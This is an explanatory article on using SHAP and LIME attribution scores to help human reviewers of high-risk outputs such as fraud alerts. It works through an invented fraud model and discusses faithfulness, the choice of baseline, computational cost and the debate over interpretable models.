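# SHAP and LIME for human review of high-risk model outputs, and their limits

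## What is being reviewed, and what do SHAP and LIME add?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. The people who read these numbers often didn't build the model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) notes that in fraud detection, credit assessment and healthcare, a model's output is rarely the final decision. Someone who is usually short of time reviews it first, and the explanation should help that person.

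### From features to a held payment

Here, a model is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes in features, which are single pieces of input such as an amount, a device record or a word, and returns a score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually works for loans. The function turns an applicant's age, income and account balance into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

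In an invented example, a fraud model scores payments out of 100 using three features: the device, the amount and the network. It gives a score of 80 to an unusually large payment from an unfamiliar device over a foreign network. The firm holds every payment that scores 40 or above. A reviewer, the person who approves, changes or rejects a model's output before it takes effect, must now keep the hold or release the money.

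Real systems differ from this mostly in size. Radar, the fraud-screening product of the payments company Stripe, uses hundreds of risk factors to score payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 counts by default as elevated risk and a score of 75 as high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments unless the merchant changes the setting. Other firms set two thresholds and have people review only the cases in between. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with an online merchant whose model scored payments from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approved payments scoring under 500 (82.1% of transactions) and rejected those scoring 617 or more (3.2%). Fraud analysts reviewed the rest, where the model's predictions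 were least certain. Only about 15% of the cases in the experiment were fraudulent, in line with the actual rate, so most of the payments analysts saw were legitimate.

Where to put a threshold is a decision about costs, and fitting a model does not settle it. Amarasinghe and colleagues priced both kinds of error for their merchant. Blocking an honest payment may lose the sale, and sometimes the customer's later business too. Letting a fraud through costs the goods and a surcharge from the card processor, and it may attract more fraud. Suppose that a score of 40 meant exactly a 40% chance of fraud (many scores carry no such meaning). Holding the payment then pays off once 0.4 times the cost of a missed fraud exceeds 0.6 times the cost of a wrongful hold. So a threshold of 40 suits a firm for which a wrongful hold costs two thirds as much as a missed fraud, and a firm with more patient customers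 would set it lower. None of this arithmetic includes what the customer loses. Someone whose rent fails to go through can suffer real harm, which is why a fraud alert can be a high-risk output in the ordinary sense: an output whose error can seriously harm someone's health, rights, money or safety. (The legal category is narrower.)

It also matters whether the review comes before or after the action. In the invented case, the money is held until the reviewer decides. On Stripe, payments in the review queue have typically gone through already, and Stripe's *Review payments* lists the reviewer's options: approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report fraud. A refund repairs most of the damage from a bad payment, but discarding a usable donor kidney can't be undone, so in a case like that the review has to come first. Unlike the invented reviewer, the merchant's analysts could also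 escalate a payment to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer directly. Escalation was much more likely to reach the correct answer, but far more expensive.

A reviewer has plenty to look at even without SHAP or LIME. The merchant's analysts saw the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet address and the card's history. Stripe's *Risk insights* describes a panel that also shows whether the cardholder's name matches the email address, how often payments tied to that address have succeeded, and which other payments came from the same card. Procedures like SHAP and LIME, called attribution methods, add an attribution score for each feature. The held payment has three of these, for the device, the amount and the network. An attribution score is positive if the feature raised the model's score and negative if the feature lowered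 it. Screens usually show attribution scores as bars. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave their analysts the model's score, a bar chart of this kind and a few short sentences generated from the bars.

The reviewer could already see the device, the amount and the network on the screen. SHAP and LIME add information about the model by estimating how much each of these counted towards the model's output of 80.

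### Four questions about one alert

A reviewer looking at that score of 80 may want to know what drove it, what would have changed it, whether it is right, or whether to act on it. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, which causes much of the disagreement about SHAP and LIME.

Attribution methods are meant to show what drove the score. If the device has the longest bar, it contributed most to the score of 80, as the method defines contribution.

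An explanation of a score does not necessarily show what would have changed it. *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with practitioners, describes a user whose LIME explanation attributed a garment's poor sales forecast to its boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, but she could not tell from the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) sorts explanation methods by the user's question, with different methods for "why not" and "what if". One of these methods is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with $4,000 in her account and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. For the held payment, a counterfactual explanation might be that the same purchase from a known device would have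 scored below 40. The reviewer cannot generally work this out by subtracting the device's attribution score from 80, because an attribution score is not defined as the effect of that one change.

Even a perfect explanation of the model would not show whether the score is right, because that depends on the payment itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. For example, the cardholder might be on holiday, have just replaced a lost phone and be paying for a hotel. The device would be unfamiliar, the amount large and the network foreign. The three attribution scores might describe the model exactly, but the payment would still be honest.

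The decision to act also depends on facts the model never received. A reviewer may find it easy to phone the customer today but impossible on a Sunday night. Rudin gives a harsher example from American courts, where judges see a risk score for reoffending called COMPAS that does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know they need to. Stripe advises its merchants to combine the reasons for a score with their own judgement and knowledge of the business when deciding whether to trust or ignore it. That advice is sensible if the reasons improve the merchants' judgement. Later sections cover tests of whether attribution scores help reviewers with anything beyond understanding what drove the score.

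### Explaining a model, or building one that people can read

SHAP and LIME explain a model that has already been built, usually one too complicated to follow. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, contrast such post-hoc methods with models that are interpretable in themselves, such as linear models and decision trees. Rudin gives an example of an interpretable model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A judge who has read those rules needs no attribution scores to understand a prediction. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input.

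Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like this and that people should not rely on explaining black boxes instead. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her first argument is that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data come as a table of meaningful features. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and her team gained more from reading the results and correcting the data. Her second argument concerns faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees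 with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether the case at hand belongs to the other 10%.

The 90% argument applies best to explanations that stand in for a model across many cases, which three attribution scores for one payment do not. But she also objects that much of what people call explanation is really a set of summary statistics about predictions, and that objection does apply to the scores. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) gives nearly the same description but is more sympathetic. It treats an explanation as a statistic of a complicated function, which can be useful in the way an average is, provided that someone works out which human question it bears on.

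Her opponents reply, first, that complex models are sometimes more accurate. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), several of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, go further and say that simpler models in general have much lower predictive accuracy. The measured gap varies by dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights all classes equally. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple readable model, scored 0.701 against 0.716 for XGBoost, a widely used black-box method. On another, it scored 0.224 against 0.638, and a decision tree scored 0.448, but the readable neural network that the paper proposes reached 0.634. So a large gap may reflect which readable model someone tried. Rudin concedes that better readable models can take work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*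 (2026), which tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, found that those built to keep a model sparse took significantly longer to train.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, offer the most direct recent reply to Rudin. They measure performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On real tabular data, four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature and 0.883 for a linear model. A predictor they built from SHAP scores alone reached 0.895. They interpret this to mean that a firm can keep the black box's accuracy and still show people nearly everything the readable model would. This is some evidence against Rudin's view, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

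I̶t̶ leans less far than it seems to.

The 0.017 gap between the black box and the additive model comes from interactions, where one feature matters only in combination with another. For example, a foreign network might raise suspicion only when the device is also new. Selbæk and Hammer say that no additive explanation can convey interactions. So if a firm keeps a black box for its extra accuracy, that accuracy comes from the part of the model that a list of separate scores shows worst. Selbæk and Hammer's SHAP predictor also pools explanations from many cases, while a reviewer sees the explanation of one.

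How much a small loss of accuracy matters depends on the stakes, and high stakes can be a reason to favor either accuracy or readability. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* relays an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) measures the trade-off for deceased-donor kidneys. Its system resolved 93.5% of the test cases with readable rules, at an average decision cost 9.1% higher than XGBoost's, and most of the extra cost came from cases where the rules were less certain. The trade-off looks worthwhile for the clear cases but doubtful for the rest.

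The other reply is that the black box is already in place. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, which favors Rudin's position, lists the massive existing investment in such models among the reasons vendors market after-the-fact explanation as a substitute for readable models. Past spending doesn't show that a model is good, but the reviewer still has to work with the model behind the 80, because somebody else chose it and the payment is waiting. A readable model would not end the need for explanation either. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that even the models people call interpretable must be explained.

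Agents raise a further problem because there is no longer a single output to explain. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. Chaduvula and colleagues say the explanation needs to cover the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states, actions and observations. For example, an agent may issue a wrong refund at the ninth step because it misread an account at the second.

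## How do LIME and SHAP explain a single output?

LIME and SHAP both explain an output by running the model on altered versions of the same case and recording how the output changes. They differ in how they weight the altered versions and how they turn the new outputs into one attribution score per feature.

The invented fraud model is small enough to do this by hand. Let D be 1 if a payment comes from an unfamiliar device and 0 if it comes from a familiar one. Let A be 1 if the amount is unusually large, let F be 1 if the network is foreign, and let both be 0 otherwise. Suppose the model computes

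$$\text{score} = 10 + 6D + 12A + 4F + 48DA$$

The held payment has D = A = F = 1, so it scores 80. Most of that comes from the last term, which adds 48 points only when an unfamiliar device and a large amount occur together.

Real models rarely have a formula this short, and LIME and SHAP do not need one. They need only the model's outputs. Three features that can each be present or absent give eight of them:

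| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Device | 16 |
| Amount | 22 |
| Network | 14 |
| Device and amount | 76 |
| Device and network | 20 |
| Amount and network | 26 |
| All three | 80 |

The score of 10 is for the baseline, the reference input that supplies values for absent features. The baseline sets all three features to zero, representing a payment of ordinary size from a familiar device over a domestic network. A different baseline would generally give different attribution scores.

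### LIME fits a simple model around the case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one particular case. LIME relies on this. The procedure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give in *Why Should I Trust You?* goes as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of ones and zeros that a person can understand. For a text, each entry might mark whether a certain word is present, and for an image, whether a certain patch of similar pixels is. The model itself may use inputs that nobody could read, such as numerical encodings of words.
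2. Make N altered copies of the case, each of which keeps a random selection of the ones and switches the rest to zero. The number kept is also random, so some copies are nearly intact and others nearly empty.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a surrogate model, meaning a simple model that imitates the complex one, to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

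In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here x is the case, f is the model, and G is a family of simple models, such as all weighted sums of the features; g is one of them. The function π_x measures how close a copy is to x. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when g imitates f badly near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty. Without the penalty, the best g might have hundreds of coefficients. It would imitate f better but be useless to a reviewer.

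Ribeiro and colleagues then fill in the general recipe. Their loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{dist}(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, z′ is a copy written as ones and zeros, and z is the same copy converted back to the model's input format. The weight is 1 for a copy identical to the case and shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The width σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks, and therefore which copies count as "near", so changing σ can change the coefficients.

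The penalty is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other, so K is the largest number of bars the reviewer will see. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the chosen features by ordinary least squares.

The running time depends on N and on how long the model takes to produce an output, but not on the size of the training data. On a 2016 laptop, explaining one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds with N = 5,000. Explaining an output from Inception, Google's image classifier, took around ten minutes.

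Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by using it to explain models they could already interpret. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, limiting each prediction to at most ten words, so they knew which words each prediction used. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can identify which features a fairly simple model used, but the test did not check whether LIME's coefficients were the right size.

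"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two ways the method can fail. First, the ones and zeros that record which patches of an image are present may be unable to express what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches will reveal why, because the tone is everywhere. Second, the model may be so nonlinear, even close to the case being explained, that no weighted sum imitates it well. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input and showing that figure to the user.

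The second problem already appears in the fraud model. With only eight possible inputs, there is no need to sample. Take all eight, weight them equally, keep all three features and allow the surrogate a constant term. The device's coefficient is then the average score of the four inputs with the unfamiliar device, which is 48, minus the average of the four without it, which is 18. That makes 30. The same subtraction gives 51 − 15 = 36 for the amount and 35 − 31 = 4 for the network. The surrogate is

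$$g = -2 + 30D + 36A + 4F$$

For the held payment, g equals 68, although the model's score is 80. For the baseline it equals −2, although the model's score is 10. In fact the surrogate is off by exactly 12 points on every one of the eight inputs, four times too high and four times too low. It accounts for 79% of the variation in the scores, and with equal weights no other weighted sum would do better, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce a bonus that depends on two features at once. (LIME as published would give more weight to the inputs near the held payment, which would change the coefficients and shrink the error there.)

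### SHAP averages over every order of adding features

SHAP comes from a question in game theory about how much of what several players earn together is due to each player. Lloyd Shapley answered it in *A value for n-person games* (1953). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this value to models. The features are the players, the output is what they earn, and a coalition is a subset of features that count as present while the rest count as absent.

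Someone must first choose a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the value function has to fill them in. The table of eight scores is a value function that fills them with zeros. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S, which usually has to be approximated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution.

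Now start from the baseline and add the features one at a time, noting how many points each one adds when it arrives. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Device adds | Amount adds | Network adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, amount, network | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| Device, network, amount | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| Amount, device, network | 54 | 12 | 4 |
| Amount, network, device | 54 | 12 | 4 |
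| Network, device, amount | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| Network, amount, device | 54 | 12 | 4 |
| **Average** | **30** | **36** | **4** |

The averages are the SHAP scores. They add up to 70, which is the held payment's 80 minus the baseline's 10.

The network adds 4 points wherever it comes in the order, since nothing else in the formula affects it. Every feature in a purely linear model behaves this way. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are also independent of each other, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value. The order matters when features interact. Whichever of the device and the amount is added second gets the whole 48-point bonus. Each comes second in half of the orders, so averaging over all of them gives each feature 24 points from the bonus.

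Listing orders is wasteful, because the points that a feature adds depend only on which features came before it and not on how those were arranged. Shapley's formula groups the orders accordingly:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φ_i is the score of feature i, N is the set of all features (not LIME's number of copies), and d is the number of features. The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term in brackets is what i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The device can join four coalitions, which are the empty one, the amount alone, the network alone, and both together. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the device adds 6, 54, 6 and 54 points to them, so its score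 is 2 + 9 + 1 + 18 = 30, as before.

### What the axioms guarantee

Why average over orders and not do something else? Shapley's answer was to list properties that any fair division should have and to prove that only one division has them all. Sarpong and Commey state four such axioms, with the baseline output subtracted first so that an empty coalition is worth zero:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full coalition, here 70.
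- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a sum of others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the others.

(Shapley's own list had three. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Shapley value*, gives it, his efficiency axiom also covers the dummy case.)

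These rules determine the fraud model's scores without any table of orders. Linearity allows each term of the formula to be divided separately. The term 6D depends only on the device, so the device gets all 6 points and the other two features get nothing. In the same way, the amount gets 12 and the network 4. The dummy axiom gives the network nothing from the term 48DA. The device and the amount play identical parts in that term, so they split the 48 points equally and get 24 each. The totals are again 30 for the device, 36 for the amount and 4 for the network. Shapley's proof works the same way for any number of features, because every value function is a weighted sum of terms like DA, each of which is nonzero only when all the features in a particular set are present.

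Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties stated for models. Local accuracy requires the explanation to equal the model's output for the case. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature missing from the case. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, that feature's score must not fall.

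Saabas, an older method already in use for decision trees, violated consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small models of disease risk. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so the cough matters more. Saabas follows the tree from top to bottom and credits each split with the change in the expected output. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B, because model B's tree tests for the cough first and the symptom tested second gets most of the joint effect. Saabas uses only one order of arrival, while SHAP averages over both and gives the cough 30 points in model A and 35 in model B.

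The uniqueness theorem is a strength of SHAP, but it is easy to overinterpret. It shows that, for a chosen value function, only one set of scores satisfies the axioms. Sarpong and Commey stress that the theorem does not determine which value function to use. Dropping an axiom also allows other scoring methods. The Banzhaf value, for example, averages what a feature adds over all coalitions with equal weight, and its scores need not sum to the output.

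The equal split of the 48 points is also a convention, since nothing in the model assigns 24 of them to the device. People seem to find the convention natural. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online participants to divide model A's 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough, an even split was the most common answer. Lundberg and Lee found similar agreement with SHAP on two other puzzles, with 30 and 52 participants. In all three studies, though, participants knew the complete rule and had only two or three inputs to consider, so the results are better evidence that the division is fair than that it is useful on a review screen.

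A firm that wants to show the interaction can compute SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues define for every pair of features. For the held payment, these would separate out the joint 48 points and leave 6 for the device alone, 12 for the amount alone and 4 for the network, which recovers the original formula. The drawback is length, because the number of pairs grows from 3 with three features to 4,950 with a hundred.

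### The same bars, but only one set adds up

LIME with equal weights and SHAP both gave scores of 30, 36 and 4, so a chart of these scores alone would look the same for either method. But SHAP's scores start from the baseline's 10 and end at the model's output of 80, while LIME's start from a constant of −2 and end at 68. SHAP's efficiency axiom requires the baseline and scores to add up to the output. LIME minimises its error over all the altered copies, and the case under review is only one of them, so its surrogate may be wrong for that case.

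The LIME and SHAP bars matched only because the fraud model has no interaction among all three features. Suppose the 48 points also required the foreign network, making the last term 48DAF. The held payment would still score 80. SHAP would split the 48 points equally among the three features and give 22, 28 and 20, which again sum to 70. LIME with equal weights would give 18, 24 and 16, and its surrogate would predict a score of 56 instead of 80.

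The guarantee rules out an explanation that leaves part of the score unaccounted for, and it gives a developer an easy way to check whether the software works. But it doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. An explanation that credited all 70 points to the foreign network would be absurd, yet it would still add up. Symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom exclude it.

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values if one changed its settings. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's closeness weights with

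$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two inputs, so it must start at the baseline's score and end at the case's score.

For three features, the other six coalitions each get a weight of 1/3, and the regression gives 10 + 30D + 36A + 4F. KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the model exactly on the held payment and the baseline, but this leads to larger errors on some other inputs. For a payment whose only unusual feature is the device, the surrogate gives 40, while the model gives 16. It is 24 points too high on each of the four inputs where exactly one of the device and the amount is unusual, and correct on the other four. Its total squared error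 over all eight inputs is twice that of the LIME surrogate.

With more features, the weights become very uneven. Among ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Intuitively, this is because very small and very large coalitions best isolate a single feature, by showing what it adds on its own or what is lost without it. LIME, by contrast, gives high weights only to copies that resemble the case.

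### Cost, and why trees are a special case

Each feature is either in or out of a coalition, so d features form 2^d coalitions. Three features need 8 values, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. If the value function fills in missing features by averaging over 100 background payments, explaining one alert with twenty features takes over 100 million model runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 features, and fraud models can have hundreds. A better general algorithm is unlikely to help much. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for some models, which means that no fast method is known for them. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), exact computation is generally feasible only when the model has structure that an algorithm can exploit.

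For other models, developers estimate the scores. The simplest way is to draw random orders of arrival and average what each feature adds. For the device in the fraud example, each order yields either 6 or 54. An average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true 30 by about 2.4 points, and it would take 10,000 orders to reduce that error to 0.24. KernelSHAP also samples coalitions, and it estimates all the scores in one regression. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than random orders did to reach a given accuracy. The tests also showed that LIME's scores can differ considerably from SHAP's.

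Even that can be too slow for payments. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to predict the SHAP scores directly, so that each explanation took a single pass and could meet the millisecond limits of a live system. Its scores closely matched those from KernelSHAP with a large sample. Another shortcut is to train a tree model to mimic the black box and then explain the trees, but the scores then describe the tree model rather than the black box.

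Tree models are the important exception, because many models that produce high-risk outputs from tables of data are collections of decision trees. A decision tree sends a case down a series of yes-or-no splits until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. A model such as XGBoost adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact SHAP scores for such a model without going through the coalitions one by one.

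It can do this partly because linearity allows it to explain each tree separately and add up the results. Within a tree, only the features tested on the way to a leaf can affect whether a case gets there, so a path with ten splits involves at most ten features even if the model has hundreds. The algorithm also sends all the coalitions down the tree together. Suppose the first split tests the device. Coalitions that include the device follow the branch that the held payment took, while those that leave it out go down both branches, in proportion to how many training cases went each way. The algorithm calculates what fraction of the coalitions reaches each leaf. It has to keep separate totals for coalitions of different sizes because Shapley's weights depend on size.

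For T trees with at most L leaves each, a depth of h, and d features, TreeSHAP reduces the number of steps from the order of $T L\, 2^d$ to the order of $T L h^2$. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the slower method needs roughly 10^36 steps, too many for any computer to finish, while TreeSHAP needs about 100 million. Lundberg and colleagues measured 0.08 seconds per explanation for an XGBoost model of this size.

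Newer algorithms are even faster. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed several algorithms on text classifiers with up to 181,000 leaves and a depth of up to 100. The original TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case, and the later Linear TreeSHAP between 7 and 87 milliseconds. A person reviewing an alert would hardly notice the difference, but a firm that explains every payment might. The benchmark also measured how far the computed scores were from adding up to the output, because rounding errors can break the mathematical guarantee that they do.

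TreeSHAP's scores are exact only for a particular value function, which users can choose. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes the two main versions. The path-dependent version, described above, handles missing features using the counts of training cases stored in the tree. The background version takes the missing values from a dataset that the user supplies and averages the resulting predictions. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different scores for the same output when features are correlated, so an explanation labelled only "TreeSHAP" is incomplete.

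### Reading the chart

For the held payment, the reviewer's SHAP chart would have three bars: +36 for the amount, +30 for the device and +4 for the network. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conventions. A bar's length shows how important the feature was, and the longest bar comes first whether its score is positive or negative.

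This payment scores 70 points higher than an ordinary payment from a familiar device over a domestic network. SHAP attributes 36 of those points to the amount, 30 to the device and 4 to the network. These attributions are relative to the ordinary payment, so the chart should state that baseline and its score of 10. Otherwise, the reviewer sees bars that add up to 70 next to a score of 80. The device's 30 points are an averaged share, not the effect of changing the device.

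The unit of the bars also matters. The invented model's bars are in points, but Sarpong and Commey list several quantities a method may explain, including a probability and the raw score from which the model calculates it. The raw score is often in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps do not produce equal changes in probability. One unit takes a case from 50% to 73%, and the next takes it to 88%. Bars in log-odds add up to a total in log-odds, so a reviewer who reads them as percentage points will misjudge their sizes.

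When a model has hundreds of features, a chart can show only the few longest bars, and it needs one more bar for all the other features if the bars are to add up to the total. Developers often split a category into several yes-or-no features, such as one for each type of network. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of these features to get the effect of the original category. A chart that doesn't do this may show several short bars where there should be one long one.

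A LIME chart looks almost the same, but its bars are the coefficients of a surrogate, so the reviewer needs to know how well the surrogate matches the model. The simplest way to show this is to print the surrogate's prediction beside the model's output. If the surrogate predicts 68 and the model's output is 80, the reviewer can see that the three bars leave something out.

| Method | What it computes | What it guarantees | Cost | Settings to choose |
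|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Coefficients of a simple surrogate fitted near the case | The best fit found under its settings, but no match with the output | N runs of the model | How to switch features off, distance and width σ, N, number of features K |
| Exact SHAP | Each feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival | Shapley's axioms, including scores that sum to the output minus the baseline | 2^d coalitions, so up to about 20 features | Value function and baseline |
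| KernelSHAP | The same scores, by weighted regression | The same if it uses every coalition; with a sample, the sum still holds but the split is an estimate | One value per sampled coalition, each of which may need many runs of the model | Value function, baseline or background data, sample size |
| TreeSHAP | The same scores, for tree models only | The same, apart from rounding | Typically milliseconds to about two seconds per case | Path-dependent or background version, and the background data |

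## Can the scores misstate what the model did?

A reviewer can draw a false conclusion from a correctly computed score. SHAP attributes 30 of the held payment's 80 points to the unfamiliar device. Suppose the reviewer phones the customer and learns that the device is just a new phone. The model gives 26 to a large payment from a familiar device over a foreign network, which is below the threshold of 40, so the firm would have released the payment if it had come from the old phone. A reviewer who subtracted the device's 30 points from 80 would get 50 and wrongly conclude that the payment would have been held anyway.

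The error comes from the 48 points that the model adds when an unfamiliar device and a large amount occur together. With a familiar device, the payment loses all 48 of those points plus the device's own 6, for a total of 54. The device's SHAP score includes only half of the 48 because SHAP averages over the orders in which the two features can be added. The amount's score is misleading in the same way. Subtracting its 36 points gives 44, but the model gives 20 to the same payment with an ordinary amount. Subtracting both scores together gives 14, which matches the model's score when the device is familiar and the amount is ordinary.

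Subtracting a feature's SHAP score can also overstate that feature's effect. Suppose a second model adds the 48 points if the device is unfamiliar *or* the amount is large, instead of requiring both. It also gives 80 to the held payment and 10 to the baseline, and its SHAP scores are also 30, 36 and 4. But a familiar device would lower this model's output only to 74, because the large amount alone is enough to add the 48 points. The two models therefore produce identical charts, even though the device decides the outcome in the first and changes the output by only 6 points in the second.

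Adjusting SHAP's formula would not help as long as its scores must add up to a fixed total, which is 70 here. In the original model, changing one feature at a time lowers the output by 54, 60 or 4 points, depending on the feature. Those drops total 118, so scores that sum to 70 can't match all three.

### The settings can change the chart

The scores of 30, 36 and 4 compare the held payment with an ordinary payment from a familiar device. If the baseline payment also came from an unfamiliar device, perhaps because the firm took its baseline from the review queue, where such devices are common, the baseline would score 16. The device would then have the same value in both payments, so its SHAP score would be 0. The amount would score 60 and the network 4, and the three scores would add up to 80 − 16 = 64. If half the baseline payments came from unfamiliar devices and all were otherwise ordinary,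 the scores would be halfway between those in the two charts, at 15, 48 and 4.

LIME's scores can change too. Suppose it gives weight only to the held payment and the three copies that each change one feature. The surrogate then matches the model's output exactly on all four inputs, and each coefficient is the effect of changing one feature alone.

| Method and settings | Device | Amount | Network | 80 minus the device's score |
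|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ordinary payment as baseline | 30 | 36 | 4 | 50 |
| SHAP, baseline with an unfamiliar device | 0 | 60 | 4 | 80 |
| LIME, only the case and its single-feature changes | 54 | 60 | 4 | 26 |

Every row is calculated correctly. A score of 0 for the device is correct if the question is why this payment scored higher than another payment from an unfamiliar device. It is wrong only if a reviewer reads it as meaning that the device did not matter. Only the narrow version of LIME answers the reviewer's question about the new phone, and it works for only one change at a time. Its surrogate, −38 + 54D + 60A + 4F, predicts a score of −34 for a payment where only the network is unusual, but the model scores that payment 14.

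So someone has to choose settings that suit the question, which is easy with three yes-or-no features but much harder when features depend on each other.

### What stands in for an absent feature

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list several ways to fill in absent features, and three matter most here. A fixed baseline uses one reference input, as in the fraud example. It needs only one model run per coalition, but tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and switching between zero, the mean and the median can change the scores a lot. A marginal baseline fills in the absent features from past cases, chosen without regard to the values of the present features, and averages the outputs. A conditional baseline uses only past cases that resemble the current case on the present features. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

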